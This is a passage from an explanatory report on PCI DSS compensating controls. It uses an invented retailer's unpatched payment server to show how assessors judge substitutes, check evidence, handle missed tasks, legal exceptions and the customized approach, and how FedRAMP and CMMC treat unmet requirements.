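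| 5. Validation | "The IT department confirmed that everything works." | "In September a tester tried to connect from 20 other computers and failed each time. From the administration computer, she tried 15 published attacks and an unapproved program. Our defenses blocked all of them. Logs show the controls running since March." | Similar level of defense, because the entry contains no evidence of it |
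| 6. Maintenance | "We will look at this again before the next assessment." | "The head of infrastructure owns the control. She receives an alert if anyone changes the network rules. We repeat the tests every three months and fix any failure within two days or disconnect the server. The control ends when the replacement goes live." | Present and future effect, because nobody would notice if the control stopped working |

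Assessor firms disagree about whether cost can count as a constraint. SecureTrust would consider a $2 million cost that is not in this year's budget, while Compass IT Compliance, like Verizon, says that cost alone is generally not enough. They agree more about the other entries. SecureTrust wants the description of the control to make sense to someone who has never worked in security, and Compass finds that organizations skip the maintenance field more often than any other.

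The weak description of the control is the most serious failure. Even if the retailer rewrote its other weak entries more carefully, it would still have no substitute for the updates, because its firewall, anti-malware software and passwords were already in place before the updates stopped and were supposed to work alongside them.

The Council expects a replacement order, but the order is not part of the substitute either, because it does not protect the server in the meantime. PCI DSS also already requires a yearly review of hardware and software, with a documented plan, so a plan to replace the server would not be "above and beyond".

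Even in the sound version, an attacker who controls one of the three permitted machines could use an unpublished method or a variation that the intrusion-prevention system does not recognize. An update removes the flaw, so it also stops variations on the attack. A strict assessor could conclude that the retailer's defense is not similar enough to the update's. A more lenient one might point out that PCI DSS allows a month to install a critical update, while the retailer reviews its defenses every week. The lenient view seems more reasonable for a server with three connections, but it would be much less reasonable for one with three hundred.

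### Can detection replace prevention?

Suppose the same retailer cannot block attacks on its server, perhaps because the blocking system interrupts real payments. It proposes to detect them instead, with software that raises an alert at any sign of intrusion and staff on duty day and night to respond. Does that provide a similar level of defense to installing updates?

Under the earliest wording, a control that only detected attacks fairly clearly did not qualify as a compensating control. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Glossary, Abbreviations and Acronyms* for version 1.1, which the Council replaced in 2008, required a compensating control to "repel a compromise attempt with similar force". An alarm does not do this, and the same glossary distinguishes intrusion detection, which identifies an attempt and alerts staff, from intrusion prevention, which also blocks it. By version 2.0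 the Council had replaced the phrase with the less specific "provide a similar level of defense", which could include detection in the ordinary sense of "defense".

The retailer's best support is Requirement 6.4.2 of the current standard, under which a company with a public website must have an automatic system that detects and prevents attacks. The company may set the system either to block attacks or to raise an alert that somebody investigates immediately. The stated objective is to protect the site "in real time". So for websites, the Council accepts a fast enough human response in place of blocking.

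This doesn't transfer easily to the unpatched server. A website's detection system is an additional layer, because the company must also write secure software and install updates, whereas the retailer wants detection to replace one of those other layers. The website needs protection in real time, but under Requirement 6.3.3 attackers must not be able to compromise the server through a known flaw at all. If the alert goes off after an attacker has gained control, the retailer has missed that objective, however quickly its staff respond. In its 2013 answer, the Council likewise treated monitoring alone as insufficient and required protection from the attack itself.

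The retailer could try to use the freedom in the objective field to say that its substitute is meant to stop attackers from stealing card data. If an attacker needs 40 minutes to find and copy the data, and staff reliably disconnect the server within 10, the data would be safe. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the attacker being slow. Card numbers pass through a payment server all day, and an attacker could start copying them as soon as he had control.

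Detection alone should therefore usually fail as a substitute for a requirement that prevents attacks. It is more likely to suffice if it triggers an automatic response before any damage occurs, such as disconnecting the server at the first suspicious connection, because it then acts as prevention. Detection can also replace a measure that was itself meant for detection or accountability. For instance, the main purpose of unique user IDs is to show who did what, and a good enough log could do the same.

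### Can a "similar level of defense" be measured?

Appendix B contains no scale, score or threshold for similarity. In principle, an organization could compare the chance of a successful attack with and without the substitute. Suppose a server has a 2% chance of a break-in each year if the company installs its updates, 20% if it does not, and 4% with the compensating control. The missing updates add 18 percentage points of risk, and the control removes 16 of them, or 89%. By that measure the protection seems similar enough, but the remaining risk is twice that of an updated server, which seems much worse. The criteria do not specify which comparison to use.

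In practice, no company knows these percentages. Break-ins are rare, and most companies have only a few servers of any one kind. Distinguishing a 2% rate from a 4% rate by the usual statistical standards would take a year of records from about 1,100 servers with updates and another 1,100 with the substitute. The servers would also have to be otherwise alike, and the Council warns that the same control can work in one environment and not in another.

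Companies can measure parts of the defense, as the retailer in the example did. They can count how many machines can reach the server, test how many published attacks get through, and time how long their staff take to respond to a new attack. These results help them reject bad substitutes. If half of the published attacks succeed, the control does not provide a defense similar to that of an update that would have stopped them all. The results are less useful for comparing two decent defenses with different strengths, because there is no agreed way to weigh a faster response against a flaw that remains in place.

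The Council leaves that comparison to assessors. The PCI Security Standards Council (2012) explained that it could not approve particular compensating controls because it is not on site and cannot see the rest of an organization's security. That reason is fair, but it means the standard for similarity depends partly on who does the assessment. O'Reilly's chapter warns that assessors' approaches can vary greatly, and that a control they accept this year may not pass next year. Most assessors would probably reject the retailer's weak worksheet, but they could reasonably disagree about the sound one.

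## How does an assessor check a compensating control?

The organization fills in the worksheet, and the assessor must check whether it is accurate. She reviews the constraint, tests the compensating control and records her finding in the Report on Compliance, which the organization sends to its acquirer or a card brand. She or another assessor repeats the review a year later.

The assessor has to devise most of the tests. PCI DSS includes testing procedures for ordinary requirements, but they check the requirement as written, which the organization cannot meet. Appendix B lists the criteria for a compensating control but doesn't explain how to test whether a control meets them.

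### Gathering the evidence

The PCI Security Standards Council describes three testing methods. An assessor can examine data such as documents, configuration files and logs. She can observe a system in operation or a person at work, and she can interview staff.

The invented retailer from the previous section has a payment server that stopped receiving security updates in March 2026. The retailer has isolated the server and added other defenses to protect it until a replacement arrives in June 2027. In this example, the assessor visits in October 2026.

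It makes sense for the assessor to check the constraint first. The assessor can compare the suppliers' letters with the vendor's public announcements, check when the retailer ordered the replacement, and ask why delivery takes so long. If the vendor gave two years' notice, that would suggest the retailer planned poorly.

The table shows how she could then test the substitute.

| Claim in the worksheet | Examine | Observe | Interview |
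|---|---|---|---|
| Only three machines can connect to the server | Firewall rules, and all changes to them since March | An attempt to connect from a fourth machine | Administrators, about temporary exceptions |
| The server runs only approved programs | The list of approved programs | An attempt to start an unapproved program | Whoever can add to the list |
| The intrusion-prevention system blocks known attacks | Its settings and logs | A harmless test attack | Staff who receive its alerts |
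| An engineer reviews new attacks every week | Dated notes and the changes that followed | This week's review | The engineer, about who covers for him |
| Staff disconnect the server if they cannot block an attack | The written procedure | A rehearsal with the backup terminals | Staff on duty, about who gives the order |

No single method is enough to check a compensating control. A test in October cannot show that the server was isolated in July, but the logs might. Neither would show that only one engineer knows how to do the weekly review and that he was away for most of August. An interview could, although staff can prepare for interviews.

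The retailer has already recorded its September tests on the worksheet. The assessor can use those results, but in SecureTrust's account of validation, the assessor also reviews or tests the control. Repeating a few of the attacks would take little time and show whether the defenses still work.

### How much of the system does she check?

By October the retailer should have about 30 records of weekly reviews. The assessor could read them all. If she reads only some, she should choose them from the whole period. Otherwise, a retailer that started its reviews in September could pass.

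Sampling matters more if the retailer has a similar server in each of 300 shops. Under the Council's rules, the assessor must choose the sample from the complete set, without influence from the retailer. The sample must include every variant of the system, and she must explain in writing why it is representative. She can use a smaller sample if a central team sets up all the servers the same way and she has confirmed that this process works. She must pick a different sample at the next assessment.

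The Council does not set a sample size. Suppose 30 of the 300 servers are no longer isolated. A random sample of 10 servers would miss all of them about a third of the time, while one of 30 would miss them all about 4% of the time. The Council encourages assessors to check everything automatically where they can, and a network scan could probably test the isolation of all 300 servers.

Only the assessor may work from a sample. The retailer still has to protect every server.

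### What goes into the report?

If the evidence convinces the assessor, she marks the requirement "In Place" and describes the compensating control in that requirement's section of the report. The worksheet goes into an appendix. Her firm must retain her more detailed working papers under PCI SSC's rules for assessor firms, *QSA Qualification Requirements v4.0*.

If the assessor is not convinced, the requirement is "Not in Place" until the retailer fixes the problem and she reassesses it. Compass IT Compliance warns that vague worksheets lead to rejection and rework. Many rejections probably end with a better worksheet or an extra measure rather than a failed assessment, so it may be hard to tell from the final report how strict the assessor was.

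### The June 2026 guidance

The Council's latest advice on this process is *PCI DSS v4.x: Guidance for Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach*, which it wrote with help from a roundtable of assessor firms and its own Board of Advisors. The guidance is an information supplement, so it cannot replace or extend the standard. Forvis Mazars, an assessor firm, found no new requirements in it (*PCI DSS*, 2026).

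In its summary, the PCI Security Standards Council stresses that an organization should document clearly how its control meets the objective and addresses the risk, "without relying on undocumented context". If the documents are incomplete, the assessor may be unable to confirm that the control is in place and working. Forvis Mazars points out that this can happen even when the control is well designed and fully working.

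There are good reasons to be this strict. Next year's assessor may never have met the people who built the control, and the acquirer sees only the report. If the explanation for a firewall rule exists only in an administrator's memory, the retailer could lose it when he leaves. The burden probably falls hardest on small organizations, which may have a decent control but nobody who is used to writing for assessors.

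The opposite mistake, passing a weak control because its worksheet is excellent, seems more dangerous. Testing is the main protection against it, and how much testing is done depends on what the assessor asks for. Verizon wrote in 2024 that most organizations do only what PCI DSS explicitly requires, and that organizations choose to produce the minimum evidence its testing procedures call for. A compensating control has no testing procedure of its own, so that minimum is whatever the assessor will accept.

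### Can the assessor help design the control?

An assessor who helped design or implement a control cannot assess it. The Council repeated this rule in the June 2026 guidance and applies it to compensating controls and the customized approach. The organization is responsible for developing, implementing and maintaining its own control.

The rule is broader in PCI SSC's *Is a QSA Employee that designs, develops, or implements specific controls*, an answer on the Council's website. An assessor also has a conflict of interest if she recommended or provided the control. She then may not assess the control or any requirement it affects. For example, if she recommended isolating the retailer's server, she could not decide whether the retailer met the requirement on security updates.

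But assessors know what tends to pass, so clients want their advice. In its 2012 answer on approving controls, the PCI Security Standards Council even suggested contacting a QSA for help evaluating them. Compass IT Compliance recommends bringing one in before writing the worksheet. Evaluating a proposal is different from recommending one, but the difference can be very small. An assessor who says "this does not protect you if somebody takes over the administration computer" is evaluating, but if she adds "so put a second login on it", she has arguably made a recommendation.

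The same problem comes up with the worksheet. Verizon wrote in 2015 that the QSA fills it in, except in a self-assessment. SecureTrust's assessor reported in 2021 that some QSAs wrote worksheets themselves, while he preferred to write them with the client. Under the current standard, the organization must use the worksheet to define its control. An assessor can probably still help with the wording, as long as the client supplies the substance. But if she turns the retailer's "the server has a firewall" into a convincing account of five defenses, she has probably supplied some of the substance too.

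The conflict-of-interest rule applies to the individual employee, not the whole firm. One employee of an assessor firm could apparently design a control and a colleague who had no part in designing it could assess it, provided the firm keeps the two roles separate. This is better than letting the designer assess her own control, but the colleague may still be reluctant to tell a client that the firm gave it bad advice. (A later section covers the separate problem of assessors' financial incentives.) Forvis Mazars sensibly advises clients to decide at the start who will advise and who will assess.

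### Who can overrule the assessor?

The Council does not approve individual controls, and it said in PCI SSC's *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report* that it is not involved in enforcing compliance. It can, however, audit an assessor firm, require it to improve its work, and revoke its qualification. These powers may make assessors more careful, but they do not provide a way to appeal a single finding.

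The organization that receives the report is in a better position to object. PCI SSC (2021) calls it the "compliance-accepting entity", which is typically an acquirer or a card brand. Verizon wrote in 2015 that a compensating control has to pass review by both the QSA and the acquirer, so an assessor's approval may not be final.

Appendix B neither lists nor limits the grounds on which an acquirer or brand may reject a control. Their authority comes from the card brands' rules and their own contracts, so in principle an acquirer could refuse the retailer's isolated server just because it considers the remaining risk too high. How often acquirers do this is unknown, but it is probably rare because they work only from the report. They can more easily notice a missing constraint or an implausible argument there than a badly configured firewall.

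An acquirer can also be more lenient than the assessor. According to PCI SSC's *What is the role of compliance-accepting entities and assessors*, an acquirer may direct that an assessment cover only some of the requirements. The assessor must mark the excluded ones "Not Tested", which shows readers of the report that they weren't checked. The acquirer therefore cannot make an inadequate control adequate, but it can keep the control from being assessed.

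In a related dispute, some merchants that need a full report used the criteria for the shorter self-assessment forms to argue that fewer requirements applied to them. GuidePoint Security's *Recent Update to FAQ Regarding SAQ Eligibility Criteria* explains that the Council had previously told merchants to work this out with their QSAs, and that many merchants and assessors had relied on that advice. In August 2026 the Council announced in PCI SSC's *Revised Update to FAQ 1331* that merchants should always confirm their validation and reporting requirements with the acquirer or brand.

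That change is not about compensating controls, but an organization that wants to use one would still be wise to talk to whoever runs the compliance program, as the June 2026 guidance also advises. The retailer should ideally show its plan to its acquirer in March, when the updates stop. If it waits until after the October assessment, it may have spent seven months on a control the acquirer will not accept.

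### What if there is no outside assessor?

In a self-assessment, the merchant's own staff can review a compensating control. Compass IT Compliance therefore overstates the requirement when it says that a control is valid only after a qualified assessor has reviewed it.

The independence rule for QSAs doesn't help much here. In a small shop, the person who isolated the server may be the only one who knows enough to judge whether the isolation works. The executive who signs the form may know less about firewalls than the employee who did the work.

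An acquirer could easily accept a mistaken but plausible worksheet unless it asks for more evidence or an outside assessment. A small merchant with a complicated compensating control should probably pay for an outside opinion, even if its acquirer doesn't require one.

### Do assessors agree with each other?

Verizon warned in 2015 that one assessor might accept a compensating control that another would reject. The warning is worth taking seriously because Verizon employs assessors, but the company gave no figure for how often they disagree.

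There is no public collection of cases, but the June 2026 guidance partly makes up for this with several completed worksheets from the Council, which assessors and clients can now compare with their own. These examples are filled-in templates and don't record real decisions. An assessor with a borderline case would learn more from 20 real controls that her colleagues had rejected, with their reasons.

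Confidentiality is one obstacle to a shared collection. Assessor firms agree with the Council to keep clients' information private unless the law requires disclosure, and a detailed account of a company's weakest server would help an attacker. But removing names and technical details would solve much of this. Verizon published statistics on its clients' constraints without identifying anyone, and the Council has already collected counts of compensating controls from assessor firms.

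The Council could also measure the disagreement fairly easily by giving the same 10 worksheets to 50 assessors and publishing how many accepted each one. This would leave out on-site testing, so it would miss some sources of variation, but it would show whether assessors apply the criteria in roughly the same way. Until somebody does this, there is little basis for saying that consistency has improved since 2015. The new examples should help somewhat, especially with badly written worksheets, but probably less with well-documented controls of doubtful strength.

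### Do the controls last until the next assessment?

In Verizon's 2015 figures, 28.6% of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing. This covers only companies for which Verizon had a final report followed by an interim one. Full compliance is a demanding test, because a company loses it by failing any one of the 12 principal requirements. Between 37% and 74% of companies were still compliant with individual requirements, depending on the requirement.

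Verizon's later figures cover all the organizations it assessed at the interim stage, whether or not it had seen them pass before, so the comparable figure for 2014 is the 20.0% of all organizations that were fully compliant at that stage. The rate rose to 55.4% in 2016 and fell to 27.9% in 2019, according to Security Management's *Payment Problems*.

Exact compliance rates for 2023 are uncertain, but lapses were clearly still common. Only 52.4% of organizations fully met Requirement 6, on secure systems and software, and fewer met Requirement 11, on security testing, so the share that met all 12 requirements must have been below 52.4%. Verizon said in 2024 that it had seen no significant, widespread improvement in organizations' ability to keep their controls in place and quickly correct any that failed. These figures are for version 3 of the standard, and Verizon thought it too early to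 judge version 4.

None of this data separates compensating controls from ordinary ones. A compensating control with several parts could well be more fragile, since it may fail if any part does. If each of three parts had a 90% chance of lasting the year and they failed independently, the chance of all three lasting would be about 73%.

If someone opened the retailer's isolated network the week after the yearly assessment in October, the assessor might not notice for almost a year. The retailer's own alert for changes to the network rules could reveal this the same day, so the assessor should test that alert as carefully as the isolation itself.

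## How does it differ from choosing another method or missing a deadline?

An organization that could meet a requirement as written but prefers another method does not qualify for a compensating control. It can instead use the customized approach, which does not require a constraint that prevents it from meeting the requirement as written. If an organization missed a deadline, a compensating control cannot make up for that afterward, although an assessor may still pass the organization once it has fixed the cause.

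### How the customized approach works

The Council added this option in version 4.0 because organizations wanted to use new technologies that did not fit the existing requirements and tests. Suppose a payment processor has built its own tool that detects malware by watching how programs behave, and its engineers update the tool by hand after testing each change. Requirement 5.3.1 calls for anti-malware software that updates automatically, so the processor does not meet the requirement as written. It could buy ordinary antivirus software, but it thinks its own tool is better. To use its tool under this option, the processor would have to go through five steps.

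1. It starts from the Customized Approach Objective that the Council has set for the requirement. Here the objective is to be able to detect and address the latest malware. The processor cannot substitute an objective of its own, whereas the worksheet for a compensating control allows a different one.
2. It fills in a controls matrix. As Cumberland and Holloway describe it, this document explains the control, how it meets the objective, how the organization tested it, and how it will keep the control effective.
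3. It carries out a targeted risk analysis, which covers this one requirement and not the whole company. Under Requirement 12.3.2, senior management must approve the documents, and the processor must repeat the analysis at least once every 12 months.
4. It tests the tool and records the methods, dates and results. It also has to keep monitoring the tool and collecting evidence that it works.
5. It gives all of this to its assessor, who devises her own tests and carries them out. The PCI Security Standards Council expects the two to agree that the control fully meets the objective, and expects the processor to understand the tests.

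The Council publishes templates for the matrix and the risk analysis. An organization can use another format if it includes the same information.

The customized control must provide at least as much security as the original requirement, while a compensating control needs only a "similar level of defense". Comparing the customized control with the original requirement is useful because the objective is hard to apply literally, since no tool detects all new malware. The assessor could instead run the processor's tool and an ordinary antivirus program against the same recent samples. If the processor's tool missed many more of them, it should fail the assessment.

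### Who can use it, and for what?

An organization that completes a Self-Assessment Questionnaire cannot use the customized approach, but it can instead have a QSA or an ISA assess it and write a full Report on Compliance. Acquirers and card brands may add restrictions, such as requiring a QSA.

The Council intends the option for "risk-mature" organizations. In PCI SSC's *Is the Customized Approach Right for Your Organization* (2022), Holloway lists some typical signs of this maturity, including an established risk-management program and staff trained to analyse complex technical risks. She calls it "strongly recommended", so it does not seem to be strictly required. She also doubts that an organization is a good candidate if it needs a QSA's help to design its control, because it may struggle to maintain the control afterwards.

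The customized approach is not available for requirements that have no Customized Approach Objective. One is Requirement 3.3.1.2, which the Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue that maps security standards to each other, lists under the storage of authentication data. Another is Requirement A3.1.3, on assigning responsibility for compliance, according to WithPCI, an unofficial online copy of the standard. The exclusion makes sense for a rule against keeping certain data, because it is hard to see another way to meet it. Appendix B does not exclude compensating controls for requirements without an objective.

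The customized approach might look like a loophole for organizations with no legitimate constraint. Suppose a retailer knew for years that its server's operating system would lose support and did nothing. An assessor who enforced the exclusion for poor planning would not let the retailer use a compensating control, but the criteria for the customized approach do not mention planning. Holloway says the approach is not a workaround and is not meant for gaps an organization discovers during an assessment. These are statements of intent, and an assessor would find it hard to prove that a retailer had the wrong motive.

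The stricter test of the control itself probably closes most of the loophole. The retailer would have to show that attackers cannot compromise an unpatched server through any known flaw, which is difficult when the flaws are still there. The risk of abuse is greater for requirements with vague objectives, because more controls can plausibly meet them.

### Can an organization use both?

An organization can use a compensating control and a customized control for the same requirement, but not on the same system. Holloway illustrated this with Requirement 5.3.1 in a 2022 interview with the PCI Security Standards Council. If a business constraint keeps one type of server from meeting the requirement, a company could use a compensating control on those servers, a customized control on other systems, and the ordinary method on the rest. The June 2026 guidance also allows this, and the Council adds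 that the company must document each instance separately.

The combination would make little sense on a single system. The processor chose its malware tool and designed it to meet the objective, so if the tool falls short, the processor can improve it or buy ordinary antivirus software. Its own design failure is not a constraint that prevents it from meeting the requirement. If ordinary antivirus software would not run on some of its servers, that would be a constraint, and the processor could propose a compensating control for those servers.

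### Why can't a compensating control repair a missed task?

Suppose a merchant runs its quarterly external vulnerability scan in January, April and October but skips July. The October scan shows which flaws were visible from the internet that month, but neither it nor any extra scans in November can show what an attacker could have found in July.

PCI SSC's *Can a compensating control be used for requirements* rules out compensating controls for a skipped scan, its main example, because an organization cannot perform a task retroactively or backdate a later one. Holloway said in 2022 that the Council had never meant compensating controls to cover tasks that an organization failed to perform and did nothing about at the time. A compensating control may cover a scan blocked by a technical problem if the merchant put other protections in place at the time.

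The merchant may still pass. The assessor can mark the requirement "In Place" if the merchant has taken corrective action, has since performed the scan properly, and satisfies her on four conditions:

- It has a documented, repeatable process for the scans.
- It missed the scan because of an exceptional circumstance. Poor security practices and recurring failures do not count.
- It has fixed whatever caused the lapse.
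- It has changed its process to prevent a recurrence.

If the merchant cannot show this, the assessor "can consider" whether the requirement is "Not in Place", which is surprisingly lenient wording given that the merchant has failed the conditions.

The main text of PCI DSS treats late tasks a little differently. A merchant that scans late is not automatically noncompliant if it had and followed a process for noticing missed tasks, finding the cause and catching up quickly. If it missed the scan through oversight or mismanagement, it has not met the requirement, but it can meet it again by documenting such a process, restarting the schedule and completing at least one scan on time.

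So a merchant that forgot a scan seems able to regain compliance under the standard, while the Council's answer requires an exceptional circumstance. An assessor could reconcile the two by failing the merchant at first and passing it after the next scheduled scan, though other assessors could reasonably disagree.

In its first assessment against the requirement, a merchant needs only a scan from the latest three-month period and a documented procedure for continuing to scan. So a new merchant with one scan can pass more easily than an established merchant with three.

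### What if a critical update is late?

The Council also says that a compensating control cannot make up for failing to install a critical security update within 30 days. Its example of a compensating control for a server that is waiting for an update is different because the vendor had not released the update, so the company had not missed a deadline.

Cases in which the update exists are harder. If a vendor releases an update on 1 March, a merchant has until about 1 April to install it.

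In the best case, the merchant tests the update on 10 March and finds that it stops the card terminals from working. The vendor confirms the problem and promises a corrected version in June. By 25 March the merchant has isolated the affected server and started blocking known attacks on it. Because the merchant has a constraint and had a substitute running before the deadline, the substitute can count as a compensating control if it is strong enough.

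Suppose nobody notices the update until 20 May, and the merchant installs it the next day without trouble. The merchant never had a constraint, so it can rely only on the four conditions, of which the second is the hardest to meet. A flood that closed the office for weeks might count as exceptional, but an administrator leaving without handing over his duties probably would not, since staff often leave.

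The merchant might also forget the update and then discover on 20 May that it breaks the terminals. A compensating control could cover the server from the day the merchant puts it in place, but the assessor would have to judge the seven weeks before as a lapse. The result should be much the same if the merchant knew about the problem in March but did nothing until May, because the merchant would have had a constraint but no substitute control during those weeks.

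A merchant that forgot to install the update has a reason to claim later that it could not. The assessor should therefore look for records from March, such as test results, messages to the vendor and changes to the firewall. She should also ask whether anyone attacked the server while the update was missing, because a late update does not remove an intruder who is already inside. The four conditions do not explicitly require the merchant to check for such attacks.

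### What happened to "Items Noted for Improvement"?

The Council has twice tried to give corrected lapses their own label or form, and abandoned both attempts. The first was the short-lived answer "In Place with Remediation". A post by the assessor firm VikingCloud, *PCI DSS v4.0 Removal of In Place with Remediation*, says the Council removed it because of feedback from the payment industry.

The second was the Items Noted for Improvement (INFI) worksheet, which the Council published on 28 June 2023. According to Schellman, another assessor firm, it recorded the requirement, the problem, its cause, the correction and the steps to prevent a recurrence. PCI SSC's *New PCI DSS v4.x Worksheet and Guidelines Published* (2023) required QSAs to use it in every version 4.0 assessment with a Report on Compliance, and recommended it for internal assessors and self-assessments. It was for internal use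 between the assessor and the organization.

O'Connor and Bloomfield describe compensating controls as "proactive" and INFI as "reactive". In their cycle-to-work example, INFI applies to an employee who missed a day because of a puncture and then bought a repair kit. The shuttle bus is a compensating control because the company arranged it in advance.

The PCI Security Standards Council discontinued the INFI worksheet on 20 March 2024 with immediate effect, less than nine months after publishing it. The Council said that the worksheet had created "business challenges" that outweighed its benefits, and that people had misunderstood it and used it in unintended ways. It did not describe the challenges, but organizations may have disliked having a formal list of their failures that a customer might ask to see.

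Assessors still make the same judgement about corrected lapses, but they now record it in their working papers and in the Report on Compliance or questionnaire. An acquirer that reads the whole report should therefore be able to find a corrected lapse, but a customer that sees only the attestation probably cannot, because the requirement is marked only as "In Place".

### What if the law forbids compliance?

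Sometimes an organization would break the law by meeting a requirement. PCI DSS calls this a legal exception, and PCI SSC's *Just Published PCI DSS v4.0.1* lists the definition as an addition in that version. The definition covers laws, regulations and regulatory requirements, but not contracts or legal advice. A retailer with shops in two countries can claim the exception only for shops subject to the conflicting law. A contract that prevents compliance might still be a business constraint, so the retailer could propose a compensating control.

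When a law prevents an organization from meeting a requirement, the organization marks the requirement "Not in Place", but its overall result is "Compliant but with Legal exception". PCI SSC's *Can the "Compliant but with Legal exception" option in the AOC* explains that the acquirer or card brand must then carry out an additional review. The exception does not apply when the law only prevents the assessor from testing the requirement, for example during a lockdown. The assessor must then mark the requirement "Not Tested", and the overall result is "Non-Compliant".

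### Can an organization just accept the risk?

PCI DSS leaves some room for risk acceptance within its requirements. When an organization must do a task "periodically", it chooses the frequency through a risk analysis that considers how much risk it is willing to accept, but it cannot use the same reasoning to skip the task.

VikingCloud's *PCI DSS 4.0 Risk vs Requirement* lists the assessment findings for version 4.0, and none is for an accepted risk. A gap is "Not in Place" even if management has knowingly left it open or has a plan to fix it, although some US federal programs give such plans more weight.

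The last column of the table assumes that the organization meets all its other requirements.

| Route | What triggers it | What the organization must show | Compliant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensating control | A legitimate, documented constraint | A substitute that meets the Appendix B criteria | Yes |
| Customized approach | A preference for another method | A control that fully meets the stated objective, with a controls matrix, risk analysis and test results | Yes |
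| Corrected lapse | A task missed in exceptional circumstances | The task performed properly since, the cause fixed, and a process to prevent a recurrence | Yes, if the assessor is satisfied |
| Legal exception | A law that forbids compliance | That the law applies at the location concerned | "Compliant but with Legal exception", after additional review |
| Risk acceptance | A decision to leave the gap open | No evidence is enough | No |

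## How do other security standards treat a requirement that cannot be met?

Under PCI DSS, an organization that cannot meet a requirement passes if it has a good enough substitute, but fails if it has only a plan to fix the problem. Other standards differ. A US defense contractor can win work with some requirements unmet, but must close the gaps within 180 days. An electric utility can keep an approved exception for as long as its old equipment lasts. An auditor who finds a financial control missing at a listed company records a deficiency even if a substitute works well.

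These rules differ in what justifies departing from a requirement, who approves the departure, whether it expires, whether the organization must have a remediation plan, and whether the gap counts as closed.

Suppose an industrial controller was built without a way to lock out someone who keeps guessing passwords, and it is expected to run for another 15 years. Its owner puts it behind a gateway computer that blocks anyone after five wrong guesses. Whether that is enough, and for how long, depends mostly on which standard the owner has to follow.

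### Federal agencies and their cloud suppliers

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the security controls for most US federal systems, treats compensating controls as an ordinary part of tailoring controls to a system. Its catalogue, SP 800-53, is far too long to apply in full to any one system, so *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53B) selects three starting sets, one each for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact, and adds a fourth for privacy. Each agency then tailors its set to the system.

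An agency can use a compensating control on three conditions. It should take the substitute from NIST's catalogue if a suitable one is there. It has to explain why it could not use the original control and how the substitute gives equivalent protection. It also has to assess and accept the risk that comes with the substitute.

PCI DSS has no equivalent to that last condition. In a federal agency, a senior "authorizing official" decides whether a system may run, is accountable for the risk, and approves the security plan that records the substitute. That official could approve the gateway even if he thought it slightly weaker than a lockout on the controller itself. A PCI DSS assessor can only judge whether a substitute is adequate and has no authority to accept the remaining risk.

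A break-in would harm the official's own agency, which makes this discretion less dangerous. But he usually also needs the system to work, and NIST sets no date on which his approval of a substitute expires. Once he approves the plan, the gateway replaces the original control, so the agency records no gap and does not need a remediation plan. The agency must keep monitoring its controls, but this may not lead anyone to reconsider the approval.

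Cloud companies that sell to agencies face a stricter form of bookkeeping under FedRAMP, the program that certifies their services. In its older process, a provider that cannot fix a known flaw on time files a deviation request. GitLab's *FedRAMP Vulnerability Deviation Request Procedure*, a software company's internal rulebook, covers three kinds:

- A risk adjustment, which lowers the severity rating of the flaw.
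- A false positive, for a flaw that turns out not to exist.
- An operational requirement, for a flaw the provider cannot fix without harming the service.

The authorizing official at the sponsoring agency has to approve each request. GitLab reports the requests to that official every month in its plan of action and milestones (POA&M), the federal version of a remediation plan.

*Managing Your Vulnerabilities, FedRAMP Style*, a guide from the assessor firm Coalfire, explains that even after approval, an operational requirement stays on the list of open items until the provider removes whatever caused it and sends evidence. A provider cannot get approval for an operational requirement while the flaw still has a high risk rating. It must first justify a lower rating, and it can point to compensating controls to do so. A compensating control therefore changes how serious the gap is, but the customer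 can still see the gap. A PCI DSS attestation, by contrast, shows a customer little more than a ticked box.

FedRAMP is now replacing this process. On 10 June 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal agencies to prioritize security updates by factors such as public exposure and whether attackers already use the flaw. FedRAMP (2026) responded within a week by making its own new vulnerability rules compulsory from 7 December 2026. Most of its older providers rely on monthly scans, which FedRAMP considers insufficient.

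The new definitions from FedRAMP (2026) separate outcomes that other standards treat as one. They distinguish a "remediated" flaw from a "fully mitigated" one, which a scanner still detects but whose likelihood or impact the provider has made negligible. The controller behind its gateway could at best be fully mitigated. An "accepted" flaw is one that the provider does not intend to remediate or fully mitigate, or has failed to deal with by the end of a maximum overdue period.

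A provider that never gets round to a repair gets the same "accepted" label as one that decided against it. The label is honest in that an overdue item can't stay "in progress" for years, but readers may take "accepted" to mean that nothing more needs to be done. Whether these items get further attention depends largely on whether agencies read the lists and object.

FedRAMP was firmer about the rule change itself. According to its notice *Emergency Test* (2026), providers that miss the December date can keep their certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective action plan, and all agencies will be told. After that, FedRAMP will revoke the certification.

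### Defense contractors: 180 days, or no limit at all

The Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. Level 2 has 110 requirements, all from a NIST publication for contractors. Before CMMC, a contractor could list unmet requirements in a plan of action with no fixed deadline.

CMMC allows such plans only within limits. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Plan of Action and Milestones requirements*, a contractor can get "conditional" Level 2 status if it scores at least 88 out of 110, or 80%. The score starts at 110, the number of requirements, and falls by one, three or five points for each unmet requirement, depending on its importance. With one exception for encryption, only one-point requirements can go on the plan, and the rule excludes several of those too. Level 1, which has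 just 15 basic requirements, does not allow a plan.

A contractor could put a gap in limiting failed logins on its plan, because that requirement is worth one point, but not a gap in multi-factor authentication, which is worth up to five. This is a sensible way to limit exceptions. PCI DSS does not rank its requirements this way, and a company can in principle propose a compensating control for almost any of them.

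A contractor with conditional status can win a contract, but the status lasts no more than 180 days, as the Department of Defense (2025) confirmed in its contracting rules. Before then, a closeout assessment must show that the contractor meets everything on the plan. Otherwise, the status expires automatically under the Code of Federal Regulations. Starting with a plan doesn't give the contractor extra time, because its final status keeps the date of the conditional one.

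CMMC's 180-day limit is strict, but eCFR's *Acronyms and definitions* describes two kinds of gap to which it does not apply.

A temporary deficiency is a fixable problem that arises after the contractor has met the requirement. The standard example is encryption software that has passed a government validation. When the vendor issues a security patch, the patched version is not validated. The contractor can install the patch and lose the validation for a while, or keep the validated version with its flaw. The contractor records the problem in an "operational plan of action", and if it handles the plan properly, the assessor must mark the requirement as met.

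Such a deficiency has no standard time limit. By definition, an operational plan does not identify a timeline for remediation, yet under the scoring rules it should include milestones and show progress. An assessor can reconcile the two by asking for steps without a final deadline, but this puts less pressure on a slow contractor than a 180-day deadline would.

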